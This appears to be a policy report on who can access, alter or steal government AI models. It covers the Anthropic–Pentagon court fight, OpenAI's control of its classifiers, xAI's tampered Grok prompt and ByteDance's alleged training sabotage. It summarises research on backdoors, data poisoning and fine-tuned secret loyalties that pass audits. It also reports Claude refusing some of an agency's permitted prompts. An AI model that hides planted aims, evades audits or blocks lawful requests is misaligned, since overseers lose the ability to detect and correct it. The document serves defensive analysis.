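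FedRAMP exists to establish whether a system protects data well before agencies put sensitive files on it, and the reviewers had said that they could not establish this for GCC High. Microsoft may have protected the data well and explained it badly, so the missing documents do not prove that the system was unsafe.

FedRAMP also relies partly on outside assessors that the cloud company chooses and pays, as Microsoft did with Kratos. An assessor that repeatedly fails its customers' products may have trouble finding new customers, even if all its employees are honest.

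FedRAMP's 2026 rules emphasise letting each agency decide whether to accept the risks, which is unlikely to solve this problem. If FedRAMP's specialists could not get a full explanation from Microsoft after years of asking, a small agency with a few security staff has little chance of doing better.

### Checking people and checking work

Judging by these reforms, rules about who may access a system are easier to write and verify than rules about what people do to it. A company can check an engineer's passport or office address in minutes, but checking the engineer's work requires someone to understand each command and the state of the system before that command ran.

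The evidence supports this only in part, because a rule that is easy to verify still fails if nobody checks. The NSA defined tiers of administrators and failed to monitor all of its privileged users, but it also failed to reduce the number of those users, which is a rule about who has access. The Defense Department's nationality rule was also about access, and for years its officials apparently did not ask Microsoft where the escorted engineers were. Unlocked server racks are even easier to spot, yet the auditors found them at three sites.

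Rules about what people do are not especially hard to write. The requirement to log every command takes up a sentence or two in the 2025 guide, but it is hard to find enough skilled people to read the logs.

Rules about who may have access also miss many of the insiders in the known cases. Snowden and Martin were both American citizens with top-secret clearances who worked on American soil, so Section 1692 would not have barred either of them. The section lowers the risk that China will direct an engineer, but it does nothing about a cleared American who steals files. It also does little about an escort who cannot recognise a dangerous command from an engineer in a permitted country.

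Officials could test the escorts' work without reading every log. At the NSA, the auditors tried to get into server racks to see whether they were locked. Officials could similarly have a trusted engineer send escorts harmless commands that look suspicious, such as one that creates an unneeded account on a practice system, and count how many the escorts stop.

Even a small test would be informative. If escorts stopped all of 20 randomly timed test commands, officials could be 95 percent confident that escorts would miss fewer than about 14 percent of similar commands. With 100 commands and no misses, the limit would be about 3 percent. The miss rate for serious attacks would probably be higher, because a skilled attacker would disguise commands better than most testers.

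## Who can reach a government AI model once it is in use?

Access to a government AI model in use depends mostly on who runs the computers that hold it. The company that trained the model may have no access to the copy an agency installs, while a cloud company's engineers may be able to copy the model, replace it or switch it off, even though they had no part in training it. The military AI rules that Congress ordered in section 1513 will have to deal with both groups.

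The best public evidence comes from a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In 2026 they argued in two federal courts over whether Anthropic could alter or disable Claude on military systems, and Anthropic described under oath what access it had.

### Four ways to supply a model

In the simplest arrangement, an agency uses the developer's own service. The agency's requests go to servers the developer controls, so the developer can change the model or its filters without access to the agency's systems. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, appears to supply the Defense Department in much this way. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), its models run only in the cloud, with safety filters that OpenAI operates. OpenAI does not say in the statement whose data centres host the models.

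An agency can also use a model in a government cloud run by a company other than the model's developer. In March 2025, the Defense Department began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security users, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The developer, the platform company and the agency each control part of such a system.

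An air-gapped network has no connection to the public internet, so nobody outside it, including the model developer's staff, can reach a model running on it. Microsoft put a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 on an isolated cloud of this kind for US intelligence agencies in 2024. Administrators inside such a network have the same powers over a model as they would anywhere else.

Finally, an agency can hold the weights itself. Meta, for example, publishes the weights of its Llama models and in 2024 allowed US defence agencies to use them. A developer cannot withdraw or alter a copy that an agency has already downloaded. But the agency may still pay a contractor to run the servers, and that contractor's administrators then have about as much access to the model as anyone can.

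The table shows who can usually make changes in each arrangement. Contracts can narrow these powers. Some deployments belong in two rows, because a cloud company can run an air-gapped network.

| Arrangement | Weights | System prompt and filters | User permissions | Logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | The developer | The developer; the agency can often add instructions | The agency, using controls the developer provides | The developer; the agency may receive copies |
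| Another company's government cloud | The developer supplies new versions; the cloud company's engineers may be able to replace the files | The agency or the contractor that built the application; sometimes the cloud company | The agency and its contractor | The cloud company and the agency |
| Air-gapped network | Cleared administrators, using files from the developer | Cleared administrators | Cleared administrators | Cleared administrators |
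| Weights held by the agency | The agency's administrators, who may be contractors | The same people | The same people | The same people |

In the last two rows, one small group may control everything, including the logs of its own actions. Cutting off the developer removes one insider threat but makes the agency more dependent on its own administrators. An agency can reduce that dependence by sending the logs to a separate system that those administrators cannot edit.

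### How updates arrive

According to Anthropic's evidence in the Northern District of California case, the company cannot adjust Claude Gov remotely once it is in use. To change it, Anthropic has to train a new model, which then completely replaces the old one. Roughly speaking, a developer can make remote adjustments to a model that runs on its own service.

A replacement of that kind usually involves these steps:

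1. The developer packages the new weights, often hundreds of gigabytes, and adds a digital signature.
2. Someone moves the package to the place where the agency's model runs. For an air-gapped network, this means carrying in a disk or using a one-way link.
3. An administrator checks the signature, which confirms that nobody has changed the files since the developer signed them.
4. The agency and the cloud company test the model.
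5. An administrator installs it, directs users to it and usually keeps the old version for a while in case of trouble.

Most of these steps require maintenance access. Whoever brings the weights into a classified network needs permission to move large files across its boundary, which the NSA tried to restrict after Edward Snowden's leaks. Whoever installs the model can install a different one, unless somebody else rechecks the signature afterwards. If the new model fails to start, an engineer may need to read logs that contain users' requests.

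The signature protects against tampering in transit, but not against anything unwanted that the developer or one of its employees built into the model before signing it.

Besides the weights, a working system also includes the program that loads the model and passes requests to it, the processor drivers, the filters and the system prompt. All of these can change much more often than the weights. A new model is easy to notice and tends to prompt testing, whereas a small fix to the surrounding program looks like any other patch. An agency that tests only new models would miss a change to the surrounding software.

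### Clouds that keep their own engineers out

Some cloud companies have tried to stop their own staff from reading customers' data. Amazon, for example, says its employees cannot log in to the Nitro servers that run customers' programs or read those servers' memory. Staff manage the servers through a limited set of commands, and the system logs each one.

A related technique, *confidential computing*, uses the processor to encrypt a program's memory with a key that never leaves the hardware. When the program starts, the processor computes a short fingerprint of the software and signs it. The customer releases the key that unlocks the model weights only if the fingerprint matches the expected value, so the weights stay locked if an engineer has altered the program.

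These designs address the problem of unencrypted data in memory, which matters for AI because a model has to be in memory to run. If the design works, an engineer who can reach the server sees only encrypted data. A deceived escort at such a company could not paste in a command that reads the weights, because no such command would be available.

But the protection covers only the cloud company's staff. It does not stop:

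- an administrator at the agency, or at its contractor, who logs in with a valid account
- a developer who delivers a bad model, since the fingerprint would match the bad model the customer agreed to run
- anyone with permission to edit the system prompt, the filters or the users' permissions
- a cloud engineer who turns the server off

The last two matter a good deal for a military system, because someone could make it misbehave or fail without reading any secrets. The design also shifts trust to the people who write the limited commands and the chip's software. There are fewer of them, which helps, but a mistake by one could affect every customer.

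### Did escorts maintain the clouds that host AI?

It is unclear whether Microsoft's escorted engineers ever worked on servers that ran AI models. The company's security plan provided for escorts in Azure Government, the cloud through which Microsoft also offers OpenAI's models to agencies. But none of the tasks that ProPublica described shows that an engineer in China accessed a model.

The sensitivity of the data does not show who can reach a model either. In June 2025, a month before ProPublica's first story, the government authorised Claude for Level 4 and Level 5 work, the levels at which Microsoft used escorts. The authorisation does not show whether Microsoft was involved, and the department got Claude through Anthropic's partners. The Pentagon's current rules still let a cloud company escort engineers from non-adversarial countries, and AI servers need repairs like any others.

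### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, apparently without alarm. According to the Northern District of California's order, DCSA gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn, the two sides began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in mass surveillance.

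On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the terms. He said that if it refused, he would either label the company a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of military work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic replied publicly that the threats contradicted each other, because one treated the company as a danger and the other treated Claude as essential. It refused the terms on 26 February.

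The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said no military contractor could do business with the company. The formal papers followed in early March under two separate laws. The department's chief information officer then told its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

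### What the Pentagon said Anthropic could do

The government's technical case came almost entirely from a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who was also negotiating the contract. He completed the memo on 2 March, three days after Hegseth's announcement. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during military operations if the company thought somebody had crossed its red lines. He also warned of hidden "biases or backdoors".

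Michael wrote in the memo that Anthropic had demanded a role in approving operations. He later explained that, at a meeting in December 2025, the company's leaders had said the department would have to call Anthropic in real time for an exception to a red line. If that is accurate, his worry is understandable, since nobody wants to wait for a supplier's answer during an attack. But a requirement to call for permission is a contract term, and it gives the supplier no technical means of stopping anyone who ignores it.

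Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a report by an AI news site, press accounts in the court record identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and the contractor as the data-analysis company Palantir. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. The government did not identify any step the company had taken to stop the operation, and Amodei told the department before the designation that Anthropic had no objection.

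### What Anthropic swore it could reach

Anthropic answered mainly through Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public-sector work. He wrote in March that the company had no back door or remote "kill switch" and that its staff could not log in to a military system to modify a model (*Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war*, 2026). The company told the appeals court the same in April and added that it could not see how the Pentagon used its models (Axios, *Anthropic*, 2026).

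The fullest account of Anthropic's access to its models is in the Northern District of California's order. After Anthropic hands a model over to the department or one of its main contractors, it cannot control the model or see the department's prompts. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the monitor cannot block a request or affect the model's answers. The two disputed restrictions were contractual promises that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce.

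The commercial version of Claude, by contrast, has safeguards that can detect harmful requests in real time and sometimes intervene. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used that version, and it refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. A vendor can therefore have different access at two agencies that both use Claude.

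The government's position moved a long way during the case:

| The Pentagon's claim in March | Anthropic's sworn answer | The government's later position |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation | It cannot access, alter or shut down a deployed model | Real-time access was not the department's "true concern" |
| Claude could "drift", growing worse as Anthropic introduced new data | A deployed model is static and cannot change on its own | The briefs concentrated on new versions |
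| Claude could contain hidden biases or backdoors | The department and cloud companies test each model before approving it | Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" new version |

Anthropic had an obvious interest in describing its access as narrow, and outsiders cannot inspect the systems. But the department runs those systems or hires the companies that do, so if Anthropic had been able to log in, the department should have been able to find the account or connection. Michael said the department had begun an audit for malicious or unintended intrusions. The government never told the court that the audit had found any, which is better evidence than Anthropic's denial.

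Ramasamy's account covers only Anthropic's staff. Employees of cloud companies and defence contractors install Claude on the partner's platform, keep the servers running and manage the accounts, and they could presumably do what Michael feared Anthropic would do. Neither side's argument depended on these workers, though they resemble Snowden or Microsoft's escorts much more closely than Anthropic's employees do.

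### Judge Lin's ruling

On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also set aside the designation under section 3252 of the military procurement code, the law at issue in her court.

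That law concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national-security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. In the Northern District of California order, Judge Lin read this as aimed at covert acts. Lin reasoned that a company that openly insists on contract restrictions is not a saboteur, and that the government had given no articulable reason to expect sabotage.

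On the original claim about access, Lin wrote that it was now clear that Anthropic "undisputedly lacks" backdoor access to models on national-security systems. The government had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so the danger it described applied to the whole AI industry. She observed that many suppliers of military software could try to slip unwanted functions into an update without detection.

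Lin's reasoning about poisoned updates relied on the department's control over the process. The department decides when to deploy a new model and tests each one with prompts that imitate the intended work. The government offered no evidence that these tests would miss a vulnerability planted by Anthropic.

That was a fair conclusion from the record, but it does not establish that the tests would work. Tests can find common faults but often miss behaviour that somebody has designed to be rare. Suppose a hidden instruction affects one request in a million. A test with 10,000 randomly chosen requests would have about a 1 percent chance of triggering it. Testers would do better by trying likely triggers, but an insider at the developer could choose one they would be unlikely to guess.

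Lin also found the government's behaviour hard to reconcile with its fears. On 4 March, two days after the date on his memo, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. In April, Anthropic and White House officials discussed working together on Mythos, a newer Anthropic model with strong cybersecurity skills, and news reports said the NSA had begun deploying it.

*The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that Lin's final order left the Pentagon free to switch from Claude to another supplier.

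### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The second designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, could review it. On 25 September 2026 that court ruled two to one for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

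The 2018 law is broader. As the majority read it, the law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. Katsas accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions, but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Bot Mutiny reports that the court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, so the two rulings conflict less than their results suggest.

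When Anthropic said it had no kill switch, the majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour through the training of each new version, and that the department cannot rely on models "trapped in amber". The majority did not need to find that Anthropic could log in to a military system. An agency can refuse an update, but it will fall behind if it keeps refusing them. This is a sound point about vendors in general, and a developer's strongest influence over a deployed model may be its power to decide what the next version will do.

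Katsas also wrote that Anthropic "encodes restrictions into Claude" and that these restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked (Deutscher, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon’s Claude ban*). The refusals at the Centers for Disease Control are presumably one example, but they involved the commercial model, so they are weaker evidence about Claude Gov.

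Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas describing the "deeply sobering prospect" of models shutting down unexpectedly and causing military operations to fail. This could mean that a model refuses a request because of its training, or that someone turns it off. A refusal requires nobody to intervene, and the fault would already have been present when the department tested the model, so better testing might catch it. Turning the model off requires access that Anthropic says it does not have, so the department would have to look at whoever runs the servers.

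Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She noted that "manipulate" appears in the statute alongside verbs such as "sabotage", and concluded that it covers only deceptive and subversive acts. She warned that, under the majority's reading, the company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk the same label.

Her reading seems closer to how people ordinarily talk about security risks, since a supplier that states its conditions openly gives the customer a chance to go elsewhere. The majority's best answer is the practical point that Claude had spread through many contractors' products, and the court accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" without investigating each use.

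### Where the case stands

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The company argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court does not appear to have decided whether to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

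The government appealed Lin's preliminary order in April, and the two sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. It is unclear whether the government has also appealed her final judgment. One of the two designations is void, but for now the other still keeps Claude out of the department's supply chain.

### What OpenAI kept for itself

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the same day Trump and Hegseth moved against Anthropic. The contract allows the department to use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes", the kind of term Anthropic had refused. Under the contract, the system will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control, and the department will not intentionally use it for domestic surveillance of Americans.

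OpenAI's technical terms are more striking, because they give the company much more access than Anthropic says it had:

| | Claude Gov, according to Anthropic | The Pentagon's OpenAI models, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Where the model runs | On partners' platforms | In the cloud only, never on devices in the field |
| Who controls the filters | The built-in monitor only records scores, and Anthropic cannot read them | OpenAI, which runs and updates the filters |
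| Can the vendor check how the military uses it? | No | Yes, enough to "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines |
| Vendor's staff | Supply the model and respond to feedback | Cleared engineers help the government; cleared safety researchers are "in the loop" |

The filters are *classifiers*, smaller programs that sort requests or answers into categories so the system can block some of them. An engineer who can update a classifier can change what the whole service refuses, perhaps within minutes, without altering the main model's weights. Michael had accused Anthropic of having roughly this ability. OpenAI advertised this ability as a safeguard, and the Pentagon accepted it three days after Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors would never hold a veto over the department.

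The explanation may be that the Pentagon trusted OpenAI more because it had accepted the "lawful purposes" wording, or that the contract limits how OpenAI can use its filters. OpenAI published only excerpts, in a statement meant to defend the deal, and the terms may have changed since it last updated the statement on 2 March. OpenAI does not explain in the statement whether the department tests a new classifier before it takes effect, or what being "in the loop" allows the researchers to see.

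Those details determine how much OpenAI's cleared staff could do as insiders. An engineer who advises officers on writing better prompts may have no special rights, but one who can edit the filters on a live military service is a contractor administrator. That engineer's clearance is weak evidence of whether a particular edit is safe. The department could require a second person to approve each change and keep its own copy of the logs, but the published terms do not mention either measure.

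The D.C. Circuit's reasoning also seems to apply to OpenAI. If the legal test is only what a company does to its product, a classifier that blocks a lawful military request could count as manipulation that denies the product's function, no matter how openly OpenAI described it in advance. The Pentagon has shown no sign of making that argument, but September's ruling leaves the choice largely to the defence secretary.

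## What could an administrator do to a government AI model?

An administrator with enough access could change how a government AI model behaves, copy it, or run it for unapproved purposes. The two best-documented incidents involved an employee and an intern at AI companies, but a government contractor could have similar access to an agency's model.

### Changing the instructions

The system prompt, which contains the model's standing instructions, is the easiest part to alter. It is ordinary text, so an administrator with edit access needs no knowledge of machine learning to change it. Suppose a purchasing office uses a model to summarise bids. An administrator could add one sentence telling the model to describe a particular supplier's past delays as minor. Each summary would still look reasonable, and officials would have no unaltered summary to compare it with.

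But anyone who can read the prompt can spot the added sentence, and a program can compare the text with the approved version in less than a second. This safeguard fails if nobody makes the comparison, or if the administrator who edits the prompt also keeps the approved copy.

Elon Musk's company xAI said its chatbot, Grok, had been tampered with in this way. According to the company's statement, quoted in Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, somebody changed Grok's prompt on the social network X without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025. Grok then repeatedly brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in its public replies. Newsday (2025) reports that an xAI employee made a change that "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". The company does not appear to have named the employee.

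xAI already required a review of prompt changes. It said that somebody had "circumvented" the process and promised additional checks, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). A rule that a colleague must review each change is weaker than software that refuses to install an unreviewed one, and xAI has not explained in detail which it had.

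The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an earlier incident in February. The company has since published Grok's prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code. Outsiders can read the published prompts, but they can't tell whether they match those on xAI's servers.

People noticed the May change within a day because Grok replies in public and the subject was conspicuous. A government model usually answers a limited number of officials in private, and someone who wanted to influence their decisions would probably choose a less obvious instruction. The incident is good evidence that an insider can get past a review process, but the account comes from xAI, which had an interest in blaming one employee.

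### Interfering with training

In August 2024, ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern who it said had "maliciously interfered with the model training tasks" of a research project, according to a statement quoted by Futurism. It then sued the intern, a doctoral student, for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology. ByteDance said the tampering took place in June and July and that the intern was unhappy with how the company allocated resources (TechNode, 2024). An internal memo accused the intern of manipulating code and making unauthorised modifications, according to a Chinese legal newspaper cited by Insurance Journal (2024).

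These are one side's allegations, and no judgment appears to be public. The extent of the damage is also uncertain. ByteDance said the interference had not affected its commercial projects or its large models, and Digital Watch's *ByteDance fires intern for disrupting AI training* reports that the company denied losses of more than $10 million. ByteDance had reason to play down the damage when addressing customers and to stress it in court.

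If the allegations are true, the intern spoiled a training project but did not plant a hidden behaviour in a finished model. Spoiling a project is easier, because training runs often fail for innocent reasons and a team may spend weeks looking for a bug before it suspects a colleague. The alleged tampering lasted two months.

Few agencies train large models from scratch, but an agency might *fine-tune* one, which means training a finished model further on the agency's own examples. A contractor who ran the servers used for fine-tuning could interfere with it in much the same way.

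### Hidden behaviour in the weights

Changed weights are much harder to interpret than a changed prompt. A weights file contains billions of numbers, and hardly any of them mean anything alone. Comparing the old file with the new one shows which numbers changed but not how the change affects the model's behavior.

Somebody could therefore train a model to behave normally until it meets a *trigger*, such as a particular phrase, and then do something harmful. Researchers call this a backdoor, although it doesn't let anyone log in. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) showed that standard safety training does not reliably remove backdoors. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, the backdoors in those experiments could survive further training on good examples, training on human feedback, and adversarial training, in which developers provoke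 bad behaviour in order to correct it. Adversarial training sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that it looked safe in tests while keeping the backdoor.

A backdoor may need little training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 doctored documents into the training data. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish.

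With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and to write normally otherwise, but the attack failed with 100. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet the attack required no more documents to work on it. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training data.

Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The researchers taught an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests unless they came with a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the backdoor, so an agency could not rely on adding clean data to dilute a small amount of poisoned data.

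A backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish is a nuisance, but it is easy to notice. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from the original training would survive the safety training developers do before release. In a related experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Their largest model is also small by current standards. The study is strong evidence that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data, but weaker evidence that 250 documents would be enough to subvert a modern government model.

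### Can auditors find a hidden aim?

A secretly partisan model would worry a government more than one that produces gibberish. Lamerton and Roger (2026) built such models in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* by fine-tuning three sizes of Qwen, a Chinese model with public weights. When a user expressed extreme views that would benefit a particular politician if acted on, the models encouraged the user to act, even violently. Otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants.

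The training worked fairly well. The three models showed the loyalty in about 70 percent of the conversations meant to bring it out. They showed it in at most 1 percent of conversations about a different politician, and in at most 2.5 percent of those about the target politician but without the extreme views.

Lamerton and Roger then tested the models, along with four variants, as an outside auditor might. They asked the models about their loyalties directly, started answers for them to complete, and had them write both sides of a conversation. The result depended on what the auditor already knew:

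- Auditors who knew only that a model might have a hidden aim or a secret loyalty found nothing.
- Auditors who also knew what kind of conversation set it off still found nothing.
- Auditors who knew the politician's name, but not what set the loyalty off, sometimes found it. The best single test succeeded in 17 percent of attempts.

The tests at the levels where auditors found nothing produced 3,150 answers in all, so bad luck is unlikely to explain the result. An automated auditor, an AI agent that holds longer conversations with the model, did no better without the name.

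An agency could test every plausible politician with every plausible trigger. Lamerton and Roger suggest about 20 conversations for each pair, and consider this too expensive over a broad range. A hypothetical list of 200 politicians and 100 triggers would require 400,000 conversations. A government might well pay for this if the model matters enough, particularly as AI gets cheaper. The harder problem is that the actual politician and trigger might not be on the list.

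Searching the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger diluted the poisoned conversations with ordinary ones, took random samples of 100 and asked another AI model to rate how worrying each conversation was. When one conversation in eight was poisoned, five of the seven with the worst rating were poisoned. When one in 32 was poisoned, one of the three with the worst rating was. At the one-in-eight rate, a sample would contain about 12 poisoned conversations, so the rating model probably missed more than half, but an investigator needs to find only one. This method requires the training data, which an administrator who secretly fine-tuned a model would have no reason to hand over.

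Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, tested detection on a wider range of behaviours. They planted 14 of them, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret geopolitical loyalties, in 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter model, and trained the versions not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each version 16 times, with ten guesses per investigation. It identified the behaviour in 35.5 percent of investigations when it could only chat with the model, and in 58 percent with the best additional tool, which had a second model write many varied openings for the suspect model to continue.

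The average combines very different results for different training methods. The best tool succeeded in more than 80 percent of investigations when the researchers had planted the behaviour with documents that described it. It helped much less when they had used example conversations, and hardly at all when they had also trained the model more thoroughly against confessing. Every version contained a planted behaviour, so the figures don't show how often the agent would accuse a clean model. The agent ran on a small model from 2025, and a stronger one would probably do better.

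Auditors who hold the weights can also examine a model's internal activity. In Sheshadri and colleagues' tests, this helped less than the best methods based on conversation. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. Researchers planted three harmless aims in two models, such as promoting an imaginary dessert called Lunaria Mousse, then looked for internal patterns that a reference group of other models could not account for. These patterns were 5 to 22 times as active in conversations that showed the planted aim as in ordinary ones, and suppressing them stopped the behaviour completely.

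But the researchers worked from conversations in which the model was already showing its hidden aim, so an agency that had such conversations would already know something was wrong. The method may be most useful for finding the cause of a suspicious answer and repairing the model.

### Which of these attacks could a contractor carry out?

Poisoning a model's original training data requires access long before the model reaches a government server. An engineer who maintains the server does not have that access, so the result with 250 documents has little bearing on maintenance contractors. It concerns people who supply training data. Souly and colleagues point out that developers often collect fine-tuning examples from outside contractors, whom an adversary might infiltrate.

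The hidden loyalties are a different matter, because the researchers planted them in finished models. To do the same to a government model, an administrator would need:

1. a copy of the weights
2. suitable training examples and the skill to use them
3. enough computing power for the fine-tuning
4. permission to install the altered model in place of the original

Someone who only restarts servers or resets passwords would lack most of these. An administrator on a network where the agency holds the weights might have the first and the last, and perhaps the third. Skill is less of a barrier than it was, since the researchers used standard methods and small add-ons to the weights. Lamerton and Roger needed fewer than 1,000 examples to teach a model a simple trigger phrase. But training the politician's models took about 60,000 conversations, and the models still often failed to show the loyalty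 in conversations unlike their training data.

An agency also has an advantage over the auditors in these experiments because it can compare its model with the one the developer delivered. The auditors had to work out whether an unfamiliar model was hiding something without such a comparison. The agency can compare short fingerprints of the two models, as in confidential computing, and changing even one of a trillion numbers produces a different fingerprint. The fingerprint does not show what the change does, but the agency can reinstall the original without knowing that. RAND (2024), a research organisation that often advises the US government, recommends frequently checking the system against a trusted copy in this way.

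Detecting an alteration made after delivery depends less on how hard the weights are to read than on whether someone independent checks them. The check has to cover the running model and every file that can modify it, and the administrators who install models should not control the list of approved fingerprints. If the agency fine-tunes the model itself, it has to record a new fingerprint, so anything planted during fine-tuning would look approved, as would anything planted before delivery. In those cases the agency has to rely on the audits described above or on a search of the training data.

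### How long does it take to copy a model?

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A connection that carries 1 gigabit (a billion bits) a second would move it in 8,000 seconds, or about 2 hours 13 minutes. At two bytes per parameter, the transfer would take twice as long.

The table compares this with copying documents. The government estimated that Edward Snowden took 1.5 million of them. If they averaged 200 kilobytes each, a figure invented for this comparison, they would total 300 gigabytes.

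| Speed of the connection | One 1-megabyte report | 1.5 million documents | A 1-terabyte model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | Under a thousandth of a second | 4 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 1 gigabit a second | Under a hundredth of a second | 40 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 100 megabits a second | Under a tenth of a second | 6 hours 40 minutes | 22 hours 13 minutes |
| 10 megabits a second | Under a second | 2.8 days | 9.3 days |

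A huge theft of documents is nearly as large as the theft of a model, but a document thief can stop after one document and still have something valuable. Abraham Lemma, who spied for Ethiopia, copied some reports out by hand. Nobody can copy out a trillion model weights by hand, and a small part of them would be of little use to someone who wanted to run the model.

### Why one large file may be easier to guard

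RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, which recommends those checks, assumes that the size of the most capable models makes unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. The weights also have a known size and fingerprint, and an organisation can keep them in a few places. An agency can't do that with its documents, which pass through thousands of inboxes and shared folders.

People also have little reason to read a model's weights, because they can use the model by sending it requests. RAND therefore recommends that even authorised staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. If almost nobody has a legitimate reason to copy a file, any attempt to do so is worth investigating. An analyst, by contrast, has to open a report to use it, so any rule that lets analysts work also lets them copy. Snowden could explain his large transfers because moving documents in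 bulk was part of his job.

Some AI companies have begun to use the large size of model weights as a defence against theft. In May 2025 Anthropic said it had limited how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights. The company can block unusually heavy traffic before much of the model has left. Anthropic called these limits preliminary and hoped eventually to set them so low that a thief would find it very difficult to finish unnoticed. It also requires two people to authorise access to the weights.

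A thief limited to 10 megabits a second would need more than nine days to send out a terabyte. But a limit on outgoing traffic would not stop an administrator from copying the weights to a disk and carrying it out. A terabyte fits on a drive smaller than a phone, so an agency would also need the disabled ports or two-person rule that might have stopped Snowden.

Size is also a weaker defence inside a data centre, where administrators routinely move whole models to load them onto new servers or make backups. An alarm for every large transfer would soon become a nuisance. And many useful models are much smaller. One with 8 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, would cross a 1-gigabit-per-second connection in about two minutes.

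Theft hardly matters for government models whose developers have published the weights, because anyone can download them. RAND sees no value in guarding particular copies of such models. An agency that has fine-tuned one on secret documents should still protect its own version, because users can sometimes get a model to repeat parts of its training data.

Once a thief has copied the weights to other computers, the agency's logs will not show how the weights are used. The agency has its best chance of detecting the theft during the copying, from records of who read the file, traffic leaving the network, or an unfamiliar disk in a server.

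### What research on weight theft has found

RAND interviewed 32 experts and identified 38 ways to steal model weights, most of which people had already used against other targets. Some involve no hacking, such as bribery, extortion or getting someone hired at the target company. The experts disagreed about several of the more exotic methods but generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk.

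RAND first addresses insider threats at the third of its five security levels. The second level, which reflects current good industry practice, is meant to stop most professional hackers looking for an easy target, but it doesn't cover insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks at that level. The third adds an insider threat programme, approval by several people for sensitive access, and tests in which someone plays a disloyal employee. An agency that relied on ordinary good practice would therefore have little protection from its own administrators.

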